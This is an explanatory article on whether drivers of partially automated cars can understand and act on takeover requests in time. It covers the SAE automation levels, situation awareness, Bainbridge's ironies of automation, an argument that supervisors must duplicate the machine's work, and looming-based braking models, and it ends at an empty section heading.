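# Can a driver understand a car's takeover request in time?

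## Levels of driving automation and what a takeover request asks

A partially automated car drives itself but still depends on a person to take over. It can hold its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, sometimes for long stretches of motorway, but all such systems have limits, such as heavy rain or a failed camera, at which a person has to drive. Often the car then issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in regulations), which is a signal, usually a sound plus a message on a display, that the driver must resume control. The driver may have been watching the road or watching a film, and now has seconds to understand the situation and respond sensibly. Engineers and psychologists disagree about whether people can do that, and about whether anyone who could do it reliably would have to follow the traffic so closely that the automation saved them no effort.

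How much a driver has to do depends on the type of system. Most of the field classifies systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. It runs from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself in all the conditions a person can. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026). The easiest introduction to the subject is still an early summary table, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, which had separate columns for who steers and controls the speed, who monitors the road, and who serves as the fallback when the system can't continue.

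| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must act at the system's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (supervised automation) | Car | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Car | Car | Driver, after a takeover request or an obvious vehicle fault |
| 4 (high automation) | Car | Car | Car |

A Level 2 car might combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle in front. The driver must watch the road throughout. SAE International's one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". This is because the system does only a small part of the job. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the previous edition of the standard, divides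 driving into steering, speed control, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. A Level 2 system does the first two, with only as much object detection as they require, and the driver does the rest. Safety therefore depends on the driver being able to step in effectively, which Phil Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, calls "easier said than done".

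At Level 3 the driver may look away. The car does all of the driving, including watching the road, but only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was built for. This domain can be narrow. A traffic-jam system, for example, might work only on motorways, at low speed, in fair weather and with good lane markings. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues list poor weather, road works, tunnels, merges and night-time as conditions that fall outside the domain and so trigger a takeover request. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both sold Level 3 systems. Some manufacturers have recently paused theirs, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow domain.

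The Level 3 driver still has a duty, which SAE International calls receptivity and distinguishes from monitoring. A person can hear a telephone ring without having monitored it, and a Level 3 driver can likewise be absorbed in something else as long as they notice the signal. *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, shows the difference in its table of duties. The Level 2 driver takes over the whole task "immediately" when required, while the Level 3 driver responds to a request "in a timely manner".

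Under SAE International's 2021 standard, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request. Lower-level systems may not give the driver this time. In one of the standard's examples, the camera fails on a Level 1 steering aid (Level 1 automates either steering or speed, not both). The aid warns the driver at the same moment as it switches itself off, and the driver has to steer at once. The standard allows this because the driver should have been watching all along.

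A Level 4 car also works only within set conditions, but it never needs a person to stay safe. A local driverless taxi is the usual example. A Level 4 car may offer someone in the driver's seat the chance to drive. If nobody accepts, the car can stop safely on its own, so SAE International does not count the offer as a request to intervene.

The level numbers describe the role that the design expects of a person, which may differ from what the person does. For example, someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. SAE International adds in the 2026 edition that the document is not a safety standard. A Level 3 label therefore identifies who should act, but not whether they can.

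Drivers can also watch the road more than their role requires. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in a car that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams while a hidden professional drove it. The researchers told the assessors they did not need to watch the road, but they mostly kept watching it, so they acted much like Level 2 supervisors. They were experts on a short ride, saying their thoughts aloud to a researcher, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a commuter would do after a few months of owning such a car.

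In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published its own scale, which stopped at Level 4. That level covered both Levels 4 and 5 of SAE International's scale. The US Department of Transportation later used SAE's six levels in its federal policy, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. In American papers from before that change, "Level 4" may not mean what it does now.

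### One takeover, second by second

A driver might be watching a film while their Level 3 car travels in the middle lane of a motorway at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second. Watching a film is a secondary task, the term for anything a driver does other than driving or watching the road.

A driving system that needs clearly visible lane markings may be able to bridge a short gap in them by using a stored map and the position of the car ahead. SAE International uses a case like this to show that not every lapse in conditions calls for a takeover. But if the markings disappear on the approach to road works and don't come back, the system has reached the edge of its operational design domain.

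At zero seconds, a chime sounds and a red message appears. The car keeps steering and begins to slow down. The time budget runs from this takeover request to the moment when the car can no longer handle the situation or would hit something. If the budget is ten seconds, the car would cover 250 metres in that time at its original speed, and less as it slows.

Within about a second of a takeover request, the driver looks up. By about two seconds, the driver's hands are on the wheel and a foot is over the brake, a state researchers call motor readiness. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites studies in which drivers got their hands and feet into position about equally fast in very different situations. The reviewers suspect this is a reflex. If they are right, hands on the wheel are very weak evidence that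 the driver has understood anything yet.

For the next two or three seconds the driver scans the road ahead, the mirrors and perhaps the message on the display. Cones are closing off the middle lane. A lorry is alongside on the right, and a car is coming up on the left. The driver decides to slow down and move in behind the lorry, and presses the brake five seconds in.

That press ends the takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. According to Liang and colleagues, experiments usually identify that input by a steering-wheel angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. ISO 21959, the international standard for these measurements, instead ends takeover time at the start of manual driving, and some researchers take that to mean hands back on the wheel or a press of the button that switches to manual.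 The same driver in the same car could therefore be timed at two seconds in one laboratory and five in another.

Here the takeover time is five seconds and the time budget is ten, which leaves five seconds to finish the manoeuvre. This margin does not guarantee a safe takeover. Takeover time ends when the driver begins to act, which is before the car is safely in the other lane, and a driver can brake deliberately without having noticed the lorry. Measured takeover times also vary widely between drivers and situations.

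If the driver has fallen asleep and does not respond to the chime before the time budget runs out, the car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop by itself. The manoeuvre depends on the car. Under SAE International's 2021 definitions, some Level 3 systems can pull over when there is a clear shoulder next to them, but the level does not guarantee this, and the car may stop in its lane. SAE International has separate terms for these outcomes, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) complained that one of them, "minimal risk condition", is ambiguous. "Minimal" is relative, since stopping in the middle lane at the start of road works reduces one risk but creates another.

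### Situation awareness

Between looking up and braking, the driver was building what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Researchers first used the term for pilots. They divide situation awareness into three levels, which are unrelated to the levels of automation.

The lowest level is perceiving what is around the car. In the example, the driver sees the cones, the lorry on the right and the headlights in the left-hand mirror. The next level is understanding what these mean. The cones close this lane, and the headlights belong to a car that is going much faster. The highest level is predicting what will happen next. The fast car will be alongside just as the lane runs out, so the driver should aim for the gap behind the lorry.

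A driver can perceive a situation without comprehending it, or comprehend it without predicting what will happen next. Someone who has seen the cones but has not worked out which lane they close may steer in the wrong direction. Someone who understands the layout but misjudges the speed of the car behind has failed only at prediction, and can still cause a crash. In ordinary driving, people update all of this as they go, usually without noticing. A driver who has spent ten minutes watching a film has to work most of it out from scratch.

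### Takeovers that the driver starts

A driver can also take over without a request, and often this is routine. The simulated system that Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested stayed on the main carriageway whatever the navigation showed, so participants had to take control to leave at their exit. A driver in that position knows in advance that they will need to take over, and can look around before touching the controls.

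A driver may also take over without a request, because something looks wrong. A comment by the blogger under DSHR's Blog's *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) separates handoffs in which the computer detects the trouble from those in which the human does, and puts a crash described by Raffi Krikorian in the second group. Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving-car division, where his team trained drivers on when and how to intervene. His own Tesla was making a turn under Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, when the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He says his memory of the crash is hazy and he doesn't know what the system was doing, so we can't tell from his account whether he acted too late or whether his steering made things worse. The car had given him no signal that there was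 a problem or how long he had to respond.

With a takeover request, the driver knows that action is necessary, and the time available starts at a known moment. The driver can respond in time if understanding the situation and acting take no longer than the car can give. Engineers can provide more time with an earlier warning or reduce the time needed with a clearer one. Without a request, the time starts when the car makes its mistake, and some of it has passed before the driver notices. To notice, the driver has to be looking and have some idea of what the car should be doing on that stretch of road. Because there is no warning to lengthen, a timely response depends on whether the driver was following the drive closely enough beforehand.

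Level 2 depends on the driver to catch such errors, including those the automation never detects. Level 3 relies mostly, but not entirely, on takeover requests. SAE International's 2026 summary of Level 3 describes human driving as "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and the car may issue no alert for an evident malfunction. The 2021 edition of the standard gives the example of a front tyre that bursts in stop-and-go traffic. The car pulls hard to the left, and the driver is supposed to feel it and steer for the shoulder. Under the standard, the driver is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror.

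The blog Safe Autonomy (2021) objects that a driver whom the manufacturer has told not to pay attention may be too absorbed in a video game to notice even an "evident" failure. It also argues that in fast rush-hour traffic, a driver who feels a wheel come off will almost certainly need longer to grab the steering wheel and understand the scene than the car will take to hit the nearest vehicle. This is an engineer's judgement rather than a measurement, and a burst tyre at walking pace in a jam is a much milder case. But in either case, the driver has to do a Level 2 driver's job after being allowed to stop preparing for it.

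## The argument that a supervisor must repeat the machine's work

Doubts about asking people to rescue automated systems are older than automated cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out most of the reasoning in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She had in mind control-room operators who stood by in case something went wrong while a computer ran the process. Other writers have since applied her reasoning to drivers, and some have drawn a harsher conclusion than she did.

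### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge used "irony" to mean circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. She wrote that designers may automate a plant because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly checking that the automation works properly and taking over when it doesn't.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task for a human operator. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person can, taking in more variables and applying more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the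 job, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept.

If a person must check the details, she argued, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement starts. Slowing the computer to that rate gives up some of the speed that was a reason to use it.

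This part of her reasoning applies only partly to cars. People could already keep a car in its lane before manufacturers automated the task, and most drivers can see whether a car is in its lane without knowing how the software chose the steering angle.

Bainbridge's account of taking over fits cars better. An operator who runs a plant by hand remembers not only the current readings but also their own predictions and decisions about the process, which take time to build up. Bainbridge noted that such operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have this time. They can act only on "minimum information", and can't use a wide knowledge of the plant until they have had time to check and think. A driver who looks up from a film at 90 km/h is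 in much the same position. The driver has seconds, while the operator might have minutes, but a stretch of motorway is also far simpler than a power station.

Lack of practice makes taking over harder. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may handle the controls like a novice again. They may also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They usually take over because something is already wrong, when the plant needs better handling than usual.

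Bainbridge summed up these problems as a paradox. Automation leaves the operator with "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already running the process.

An operator might escape the paradox by staying involved and working out each decision alongside the computer. But Bainbridge cited a finding by A. R. Ephrath that a system performed worse when a computer helped the operator, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. This is the most direct evidence in her paper that supervising can mean doing the job twice, but it is limited. She cited a talk Ephrath gave at a NATO symposium in Denmark in 1980, and she gave no figures and did not describe the task.

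Bainbridge also cited a study by Ephrath and L. R. Young, which found that people controlled a single quantity better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that computer help is most useful when the workload is high. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think during an emergency. So a supervisor may sometimes have more attention for the decisions that matter, even if in Ephrath's 1980 study checking the machine took more effort than the machine saved.

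Bainbridge made recommendations for partly automated plants rather than concluding that designers should give up on them. Her recommendations depended on how fast a process changes, how often it fails and how cheaply operators can shut it down. They included alarms, regular practice at the controls or on a simulator and, for failures that unfold within seconds, a reliable automatic response.

### From control rooms to cars

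Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, made the stronger claim that designers should avoid the middle of the range. Around 1990 he described automation with an "intermediate level of intelligence", which could take over work people used to do but could not handle every abnormality. He wanted designers to make it either less or more intelligent, although he blamed the trouble on poor feedback to the people in charge, not on automation itself.

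By September 2013, lawmakers in several US states and delegates at the United Nations were debating how to regulate automated cars, and a leading idea was that drivers should supervise them. *Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot*, an essay published that month on the website Driverless Future, argued that such supervision was neither necessary nor possible. One objection was that people stop paying attention to a car that drives well for many miles. Another was that even a driver who stayed alert for the whole journey would still need a way to know what the car could handle.

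A manufacturer could explain in a few lines the limits of a system that works only in motorway traffic jams. The essay argued that once a car can also drive in rain and on city streets, the manufacturer can no longer describe its limits concisely and the average driver can't memorise them. A driver who sees a cyclist wobbling ahead may know exactly what they would do and still have to guess whether the car is about to do it. Waiting to find out uses up the time in which they could have acted, but if they step in whenever they are unsure, they are doing most of the driving.

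The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) describes a test-track study at Volvo in which almost 30% of drivers let the car drive straight into an object, even though alerts had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. These drivers said afterwards that they had seen the object but had trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late. The participants were Volvo employees, who may trust a Volvo more than other people would, but the result shows that a driver can watch the road and still fail to intervene.

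The 2013 essay's solution was for the car to recognise its own limits. Since it has sensors and continuously assesses its surroundings, it should detect when it can't handle a situation and ask the driver to take over. Level 3 is supposed to work roughly this way. However, this helps only with limits the car can detect. If the car mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking, nothing would trigger a request.

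The essay then pointed out that a car can't hand over the moment a downpour begins, because the driver needs more than a few seconds to turn back to the road and assess the situation. The car therefore has to cope with heavy rain for that long. If it can do so safely, the essay argued, it can probably drive long distances in heavy rain, and so would hardly need the driver. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an hour is 360 times as long as a ten-second takeover, and a risk that is tolerable during a takeover could be unacceptable over a whole journey. A car can also slow down for those ten seconds. Still, for every extra second of warning the driver gets, the automation has to drive for another second in the conditions it handles worst.

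Supporters of supervision often compared the driver to an airline pilot on autopilot. The essay rejected the comparison because supervising is a pilot's main job, pilots train for it continually, and flying rarely demands a split-second reaction. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk to a conference on automated vehicles, Norman (2014) said that an airliner may be 10 kilometres up when something fails, which can leave the crew several minutes to work out the problem, while a driver has one or two seconds. At 60 mph, a car travels about 27 to 54 metres in that time. Citing Bainbridge, he concluded that "the dangers lie in partial automation".

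One or two seconds is a reasonable figure for a car that swerves without warning, but Norman applied it too widely, to Levels 2 and 3 together. The definition of Level 3 that he quoted, from the scale NHTSA published in 2013, gives the driver a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". For a ten-second takeover request, the answer depends on what people can do in ten seconds. Norman returned to the subject with Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016), which warned that automation might free drivers' hands but "demand more from our minds".

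Recent writers have applied the same reasoning to people who check the output of other AI systems. Uwe Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, argues that to monitor an AI system properly, a person would have to do "the exact work" it does all day long, which is no longer possible once the system has taken over the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it, although the reviewer has to assess each decision as an expert in the task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports a result similar to Ephrath's. Workers who handed whole tasks to AI, and so spent their time reviewing and debugging, were 17.7% slower than people working without it, while workers who used it as an aid were 24.3% faster. But checking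 can take less work than doing the task. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), people have less to do when a computer can test the output automatically, although knowing that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one. Reviewers of text or code can also take their time, which a driver cannot. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes AI drafting a 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and a reviewer then spending hours on it.

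### The duplication argument

Applied to a car, these ideas combine into what can go by the name of the duplication argument: to intervene in time, a supervisor must repeat most of the automation's mental work. None of these writers sets it out in full, but it runs like this:

1. To intervene correctly, a driver must know what is happening around the car and what to do about it.
2. Only work like the automation's own (perceiving, predicting and deciding) yields that knowledge.
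3. A driver who starts this work when the need arises can't finish it within the time budget.
4. So the driver must do the work continuously while the car drives itself.
5. People can't keep this up, and if they could, the automation would save them little.
6. So partial automation is unsafe by design.

The fourth premise follows from the first three, but the conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises. A driver who managed to keep track of the traffic continuously would be safe, though the car would save them little effort. The argument therefore shows only that partial automation is either unsafe or pointless. Whether it is unsafe also depends on how it compares with ordinary driving. People get tired and distracted in ordinary cars too, so drivers could supervise a system badly and still crash less often than they would without it.

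At Level 2, premise 4 needs no proof because constant watching is already the rule. Premises 1 to 3 explain why the rule exists, and they are most convincing when the car makes a mistake without any signal. The dispute is therefore about premise 5, particularly whether ordinary people can watch a competent machine for hours and remain ready to correct it.

A Level 3 driver may look away, so the design depends on premise 4 being false. The dispute here is mainly about premise 3. If drivers can't work out what is happening and what to do within the time budget, Level 3 has a serious problem however long people can concentrate, because the manufacturer has told them they don't have to. If they can, they don't need to follow the traffic beforehand, and the argument fails for takeovers that the car requests. It would still apply to failures that come without a request, such as a burst tyre.

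The argument could also fail at premise 1, because some interventions require little understanding. If braking gently in the lane were nearly always the right response, a driver could learn it as a habit and work out the details afterwards. At the road works in the earlier example, slowing down would have given the driver some time, but choosing a gap required knowing about the lorry and the fast car behind. The strength of this objection depends on how often takeovers require so little understanding.

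Premise 2 is open to two objections. One is that noticing an error may take less work than driving. A passenger can tell that a car is drifting towards a barrier without calculating how far to turn the wheel. But noticing the drift isn't enough to know whether the next lane is free. A driving instructor has to be ready to act, and so watches the road at least as closely as the learner who is steering. If a supervising driver is more like the instructor than the passenger, automation saves physical work but very little mental work. Some people might still find that worth having on a long journey, which would weaken the second half of premise 5.

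The other objection is that the driver may not have to gather all the knowledge alone. The car has already detected the cones and the approaching traffic, and a display could point them out. How much this helps depends on whether the information is correct and how quickly the driver can absorb it. Bainbridge speculated that a control room operator with an excellent display might learn less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. This concern matters more for someone who has to understand a plant over months than for a driver choosing a lane.

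The comparison with control rooms does little to establish premise 3. Bainbridge's operators took up to half an hour to get a feel for a plant, but drivers already know how motorways work and may have glanced up a few times during the film. They need to understand only enough of the situation to make the next manoeuvre safely. How long that takes has to be measured, and it may differ between an empty road and a closing lane in heavy traffic.

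The argument also assumes that a car will crash if its driver responds late or badly. This is often true when the car has not detected its own failure. But a car that detects when it has reached its limits and can stop by itself without creating much new danger may not need the driver to intervene correctly within seconds.

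## What a driver must understand in order to take over

Premise 1 of the duplication argument is that a driver can't intervene correctly without knowing what is happening around the car and what to do about it. Premise 2 is that the driver can get this knowledge only by doing work like the automation's own. Both premises are vague about how much the driver has to know. Sometimes a driver can intervene correctly while understanding very little about the traffic, for example by braking because the car in front suddenly looks very large.

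### Three meanings of duplication

A driver doesn't need to repeat the car's calculations to reach a good decision, just as you can tell that a satnav is directing you into a river without working out the shortest route yourself. Many times a second, the software picks out objects in the sensor data, estimates their speeds, projects their paths and calculates how far to turn the wheel. No driver could do this, and Bainbridge's claim that people can't check a computer's decisions in real time is largely about repeating the computer's calculations.

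A supervisor could instead rebuild a picture of the traffic, called situation awareness, which serves the same purpose as the software's picture but is much coarser. "Lorry on the right, space behind it, fast car coming up on the left" contains no exact distances or speeds, but it is enough to choose a gap. Building this picture still requires the supervisor to perceive, understand and predict, which is the kind of work premise 2 describes.

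A driver could also recognise the right action from a cue, with hardly any mental picture of the situation. For example, a driver who sees brake lights come on ahead moves a foot to the brake. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced fire commanders made many of their decisions similarly. They rarely compared options, but recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what usually worked in it. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It depends on practice, and drivers have years of practice at braking behind slowing cars but almost none at taking over from an automated system where a lane closes.

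Premise 2 is worth testing only if it means that a driver must understand the situation on the road to take over. It is false if it means that the driver must repeat the car's computation, and trivially true if any response to a cue, even flinching, counts as repeating it.

Premise 1 also combines three things that a driver can know separately: what is happening on the road, why the car is asking for help, and what to do. A driver who reads that the car has lost the lane markings still has to find out where a nearby lorry is. A driver who sees traffic cones can choose the right gap without knowing which of the system's limits caused the request. A passenger who shouts "Brake!" tells the driver only what to do.

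### Four takeover requests

How much of this a driver needs depends on the situation.

| Situation | What the driver must know about the road | Does the reason for the request matter? | Is braking alone safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings end | Where the lane goes and, if it closes, who is alongside and behind | Very little | Only if the lane continues and the car stays in it |
| Stopped vehicle ahead | That it is in the car's path; before a lane change, who is alongside and behind | Very little, once the driver sees the vehicle | Usually, if there is room to stop and following traffic can stop too |
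| Person beside the motorway | Whether the person is about to step out | Yes, because it tells the driver whom to watch | Only if the driver starts early |
| Sensor fault on an empty road | That the road is empty and which way it goes | Yes, for the rest of the journey | Slowing down is safe, but stopping in the lane may not be |

When the lane markings end, steering may be more urgent than braking. On a bend, a driver who brakes but doesn't steer will still leave the lane, only more slowly. Drivers may be able to correct the steering by responding to the drift itself. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found that when automated steering failed, drivers' response times and corrections depended on how severe the failure was. They also depended on cognitive load, so the response wasn't a pure reflex. Those drivers had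 no warning and only had to get back on course. At road works that close the lane, the driver must also decide where to go.

*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, describes an experiment similar to the case of the stopped vehicle, except that the vehicle ahead was slow. Twenty-five people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h towards a vehicle doing 58 km/h. Twelve seconds before the car would have reached it, the seat vibrated to request a takeover. A group of cars was approaching from behind in the left lane at 150 km/h. In some trials the group was about 165 metres back, which left room to overtake, and in others it was only about 50 metres back. Drivers could not tell which by looking at the road ahead.

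With only the vibration to help them, the drivers made the right manoeuvre in 96% of the takeovers when there was room to pull out ahead of the approaching cars, and in 77% when there wasn't. In the other 23%, they pulled out dangerously in front of those cars. Braking and staying in lane would have been safe every time, although the researchers counted waiting for the cars to pass as a failure when there was room to go first. So the drivers needed to know about the traffic behind them to overtake safely, but not to avoid hitting the slow vehicle.

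In the same experiment, a visual cue made drivers brake more often but did not improve their decisions. When a blue sphere on the display highlighted the slow vehicle, drivers braked in 33% of the takeovers in which they had room to overtake, up from 12% without the sphere. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that some drivers took the sphere as a sign of danger.

Braking is less reliable when the danger depends on what a person will do next. *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, describes a simulated car approaching a broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder at 120 km/h, with someone standing beside the vehicle. The car could keep driving, but it could not determine what the person intended. Six seconds before reaching the person, it asked the driver to monitor the situation, which is a milder request than a takeover. Two seconds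 later, the person walked into the lane. In a second critical scene, a roadworks machine rolled into the lane with the same timing.

Drivers did nothing in 10 of 33 of these emergencies when they were watching the road with their hands off the wheel, and in 2 of 20 when they had put their hands on the wheel. Some had expected the automation to deal with it. Everyone who intervened steered, with or without braking. On average they acted 2.1 seconds after the situation became critical. If a driver had braked hard at that point, at 8 metres per second squared, the car would still have been doing about 37 km/h when it reached the person. Braking straight after the monitoring request would have left room to stop, but it would have meant an emergency stop on a motorway for someone who might never have moved.

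The drivers therefore had to predict what would happen. In a comparison group who drove the same route manually, drivers moved over in 21% of these scenes before anything had entered their lane. Gold and colleagues excluded those cases because they wanted to measure reactions to the emergency itself. The cases still matter for premise 2, because these drivers had understood the scene well enough to avoid the emergency.

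When a sensor fails on an empty road, the driver only has to take the wheel and carry on, and can do this as soon as the chime sounds. The driver needs to look at the road but has no other vehicles to keep track of. A driver who doesn't know the reason for the request may waste a few seconds searching for an obstacle, or decide that it was a false alarm. Knowing the reason matters more later on. If the front radar has failed, automatic emergency braking may have failed too, and a driver who doesn't know that could rely on the braking ten minutes later.

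### How drivers brake without working anything out

As a car gets closer to an obstacle, the obstacle's image on the driver's retina grows, slowly at first and then very quickly. Researchers call this looming. If θ is the angle that the obstacle takes up in the driver's view, dividing it by its rate of growth gives a quantity called tau:

τ = θ / (dθ/dt)

Tau is approximately the time left before a collision at the current closing speed. An obstacle of width W at a distance s takes up an angle of about W/s. If the gap is closing at a speed c, that angle grows at a rate of about Wc/s². Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels the width and leaves s/c, the distance divided by the closing speed. The driver's eyes therefore receive information about the time to collision even if the driver doesn't know the obstacle's size, its distance or the closing speed.

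Models of braking usually use the inverse, 1/τ, which rises as a collision gets nearer. Four seconds from impact, it is 0.25 per second.

Looming comes late as a cue for takeovers. Suppose a driver approaches a stopped car 1.8 metres wide at 90 km/h. The car's image widens by only about 0.04 degrees per second when it is ten seconds away, and by about 1 degree per second, 25 times as fast, when it is two seconds away. If the time budget is ten seconds, a driver who waits for strong looming will use up most of it before braking.

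The simplest theory of how looming leads to braking is that drivers brake once it passes a fixed threshold. A competing theory is that they accumulate evidence over time, so weak looming for three seconds might have the same effect as strong looming for one. Svard et al. (2017), in *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control*, used an accumulation model to explain when drivers brake before a crash. Its central equation, in slightly simplified notation, is:

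dA/dt = kε − m + noise

A is the evidence accumulated so far, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. The input, ε, is the difference between the looming the driver sees (as 1/τ) and the looming the driver expected. The constant k determines how strongly this difference counts, and m stands for all the other evidence for and against braking. The equation has no terms for lanes, lorries or intentions. The noise explains why the same person doesn't brake at exactly the same moment every time.

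*How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) fitted this model to data from 49 people in a driving simulator. They followed a van at 100 km/h, first with ordinary cruise control, which only held the speed, and then with adaptive cruise control, which normally braked for them. Twice, the van braked and the adaptive system neither braked nor gave a warning. Drivers took longer to brake in these failures than with ordinary cruise control. Everyone used adaptive cruise control second, so tiredness might account for some of the delay.

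For ordinary cruise control, the best fit had k = 4.8 and m = 0.025. If looming stayed at 0.25 per second and the driver had expected none, the evidence would reach 1 in about 0.9 seconds, ignoring noise. Real looming would keep growing, so this is only an illustration. The researchers then tried two explanations for the delay with adaptive cruise control. The first was that supervising made drivers less alert, which lowered k to 1.6. The same looming would then take about 2.7 seconds to trigger braking. The second was that k stayed at 4.8, but drivers expected the looming they would see if the system were braking properly and accumulated only the excess as evidence. If they expected 0.15 of the 0.25, they would brake after about 2.2 seconds.

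The second explanation gives the duplication argument some support, because a driver who compares the van's approach with what a working cruise control would produce is running a small, rough copy of the automation. The researchers assumed a perfect copy for simplicity. In a questionnaire afterwards, 27 of the 49 drivers said they first realised something was wrong because the system hadn't handled the situation as they expected. The lower-alertness model doesn't require such a copy, and it fitted the response times slightly better, but it had an extra adjustable parameter and predicted a pattern across braking strengths that the experiment didn't confirm. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right. Even if drivers do have such a copy, it only has to predict how quickly the gap should be closing, which is a small part of what an automated car computes.

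Other evidence also favours looming over fixed reaction times. Safe-D (2021), a US transport-safety research centre, reported that looming-based models captured drivers' responses better than traditional reaction-time models. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) is a wider review of 28 publications on drivers and pedestrians. In several comparisons, accumulation models explained the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or threshold, but they didn't consistently beat other kinds of model. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data, and 23 of the 28 share an author with the review. The review also excludes automated takeovers. One early model in the review worked for drivers behind a slowing vehicle but predicted braking too early behind a stationary one, which is the situation closest to the stopped vehicle considered here.

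Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, fitted an equation to 822 Level 2 takeovers on real roads in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. In this equation, doubling the looming doubles the braking, and the response is stronger at high speeds and in short gaps. Given the actual movements of the vehicle ahead, the equation typically reproduced the gap over those five seconds to within about 1.3 metres. A standard traffic model that isn't built around looming did almost equally well, so the fit doesn't prove that looming was the cue. The researchers had also removed takeovers that led straight into an intentional lane change or a turn. The remaining takeovers required fewer decisions from the driver, so they are the ones in which a simple rule is most likely to work.

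Requested takeovers raise a further question, because the chime itself could trigger a response. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, argue that a takeover is more than a reflex to the warning. They put 64 drivers through eight simulated takeovers each, 150 metres before road works, which left about 5 seconds at 100 km/h and 13 seconds at 40 km/h. Their model has the form:

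dx/dt = g + noise

Here x is the evidence for taking over and g is the average rate at which it builds up. The driver acts when x reaches a boundary, which gets lower over time. A separate "non-decision time" covers noticing the warning and moving the hands and feet.

In the fitted model, faster driving made evidence build up more quickly. Experienced drivers started with a slightly higher boundary, which the researchers interpret as more caution. Drivers who had read that the system was reliable had a non-decision time about a third of a second longer than those who had read that it was unreliable, although both groups used the same system. But the researchers had decided beforehand which part of the process each factor could affect, based partly on Klein's theory. For instance, they let experience change only the boundary, so the fit can't show whether experience also helps drivers gather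 evidence faster. They had also told participants to monitor the car throughout, so the study didn't test drivers who were absorbed in something else, such as a film.

Sheng and colleagues modelled takeover time, so they can estimate when a driver will act, but not whether the driver will steer into a lorry. Other models do include a choice, such as one Bontje and colleagues describe that predicts whether drivers will brake or steer in an emergency. Its predictions matched drivers' steering when the vehicle ahead braked, but not when another vehicle cut in. Accumulation can explain a good deal about when people brake, but it has explained much less about how they choose between manoeuvres, and a driver would need to understand the situation to make that choice.

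### When a pilot obeys a machine

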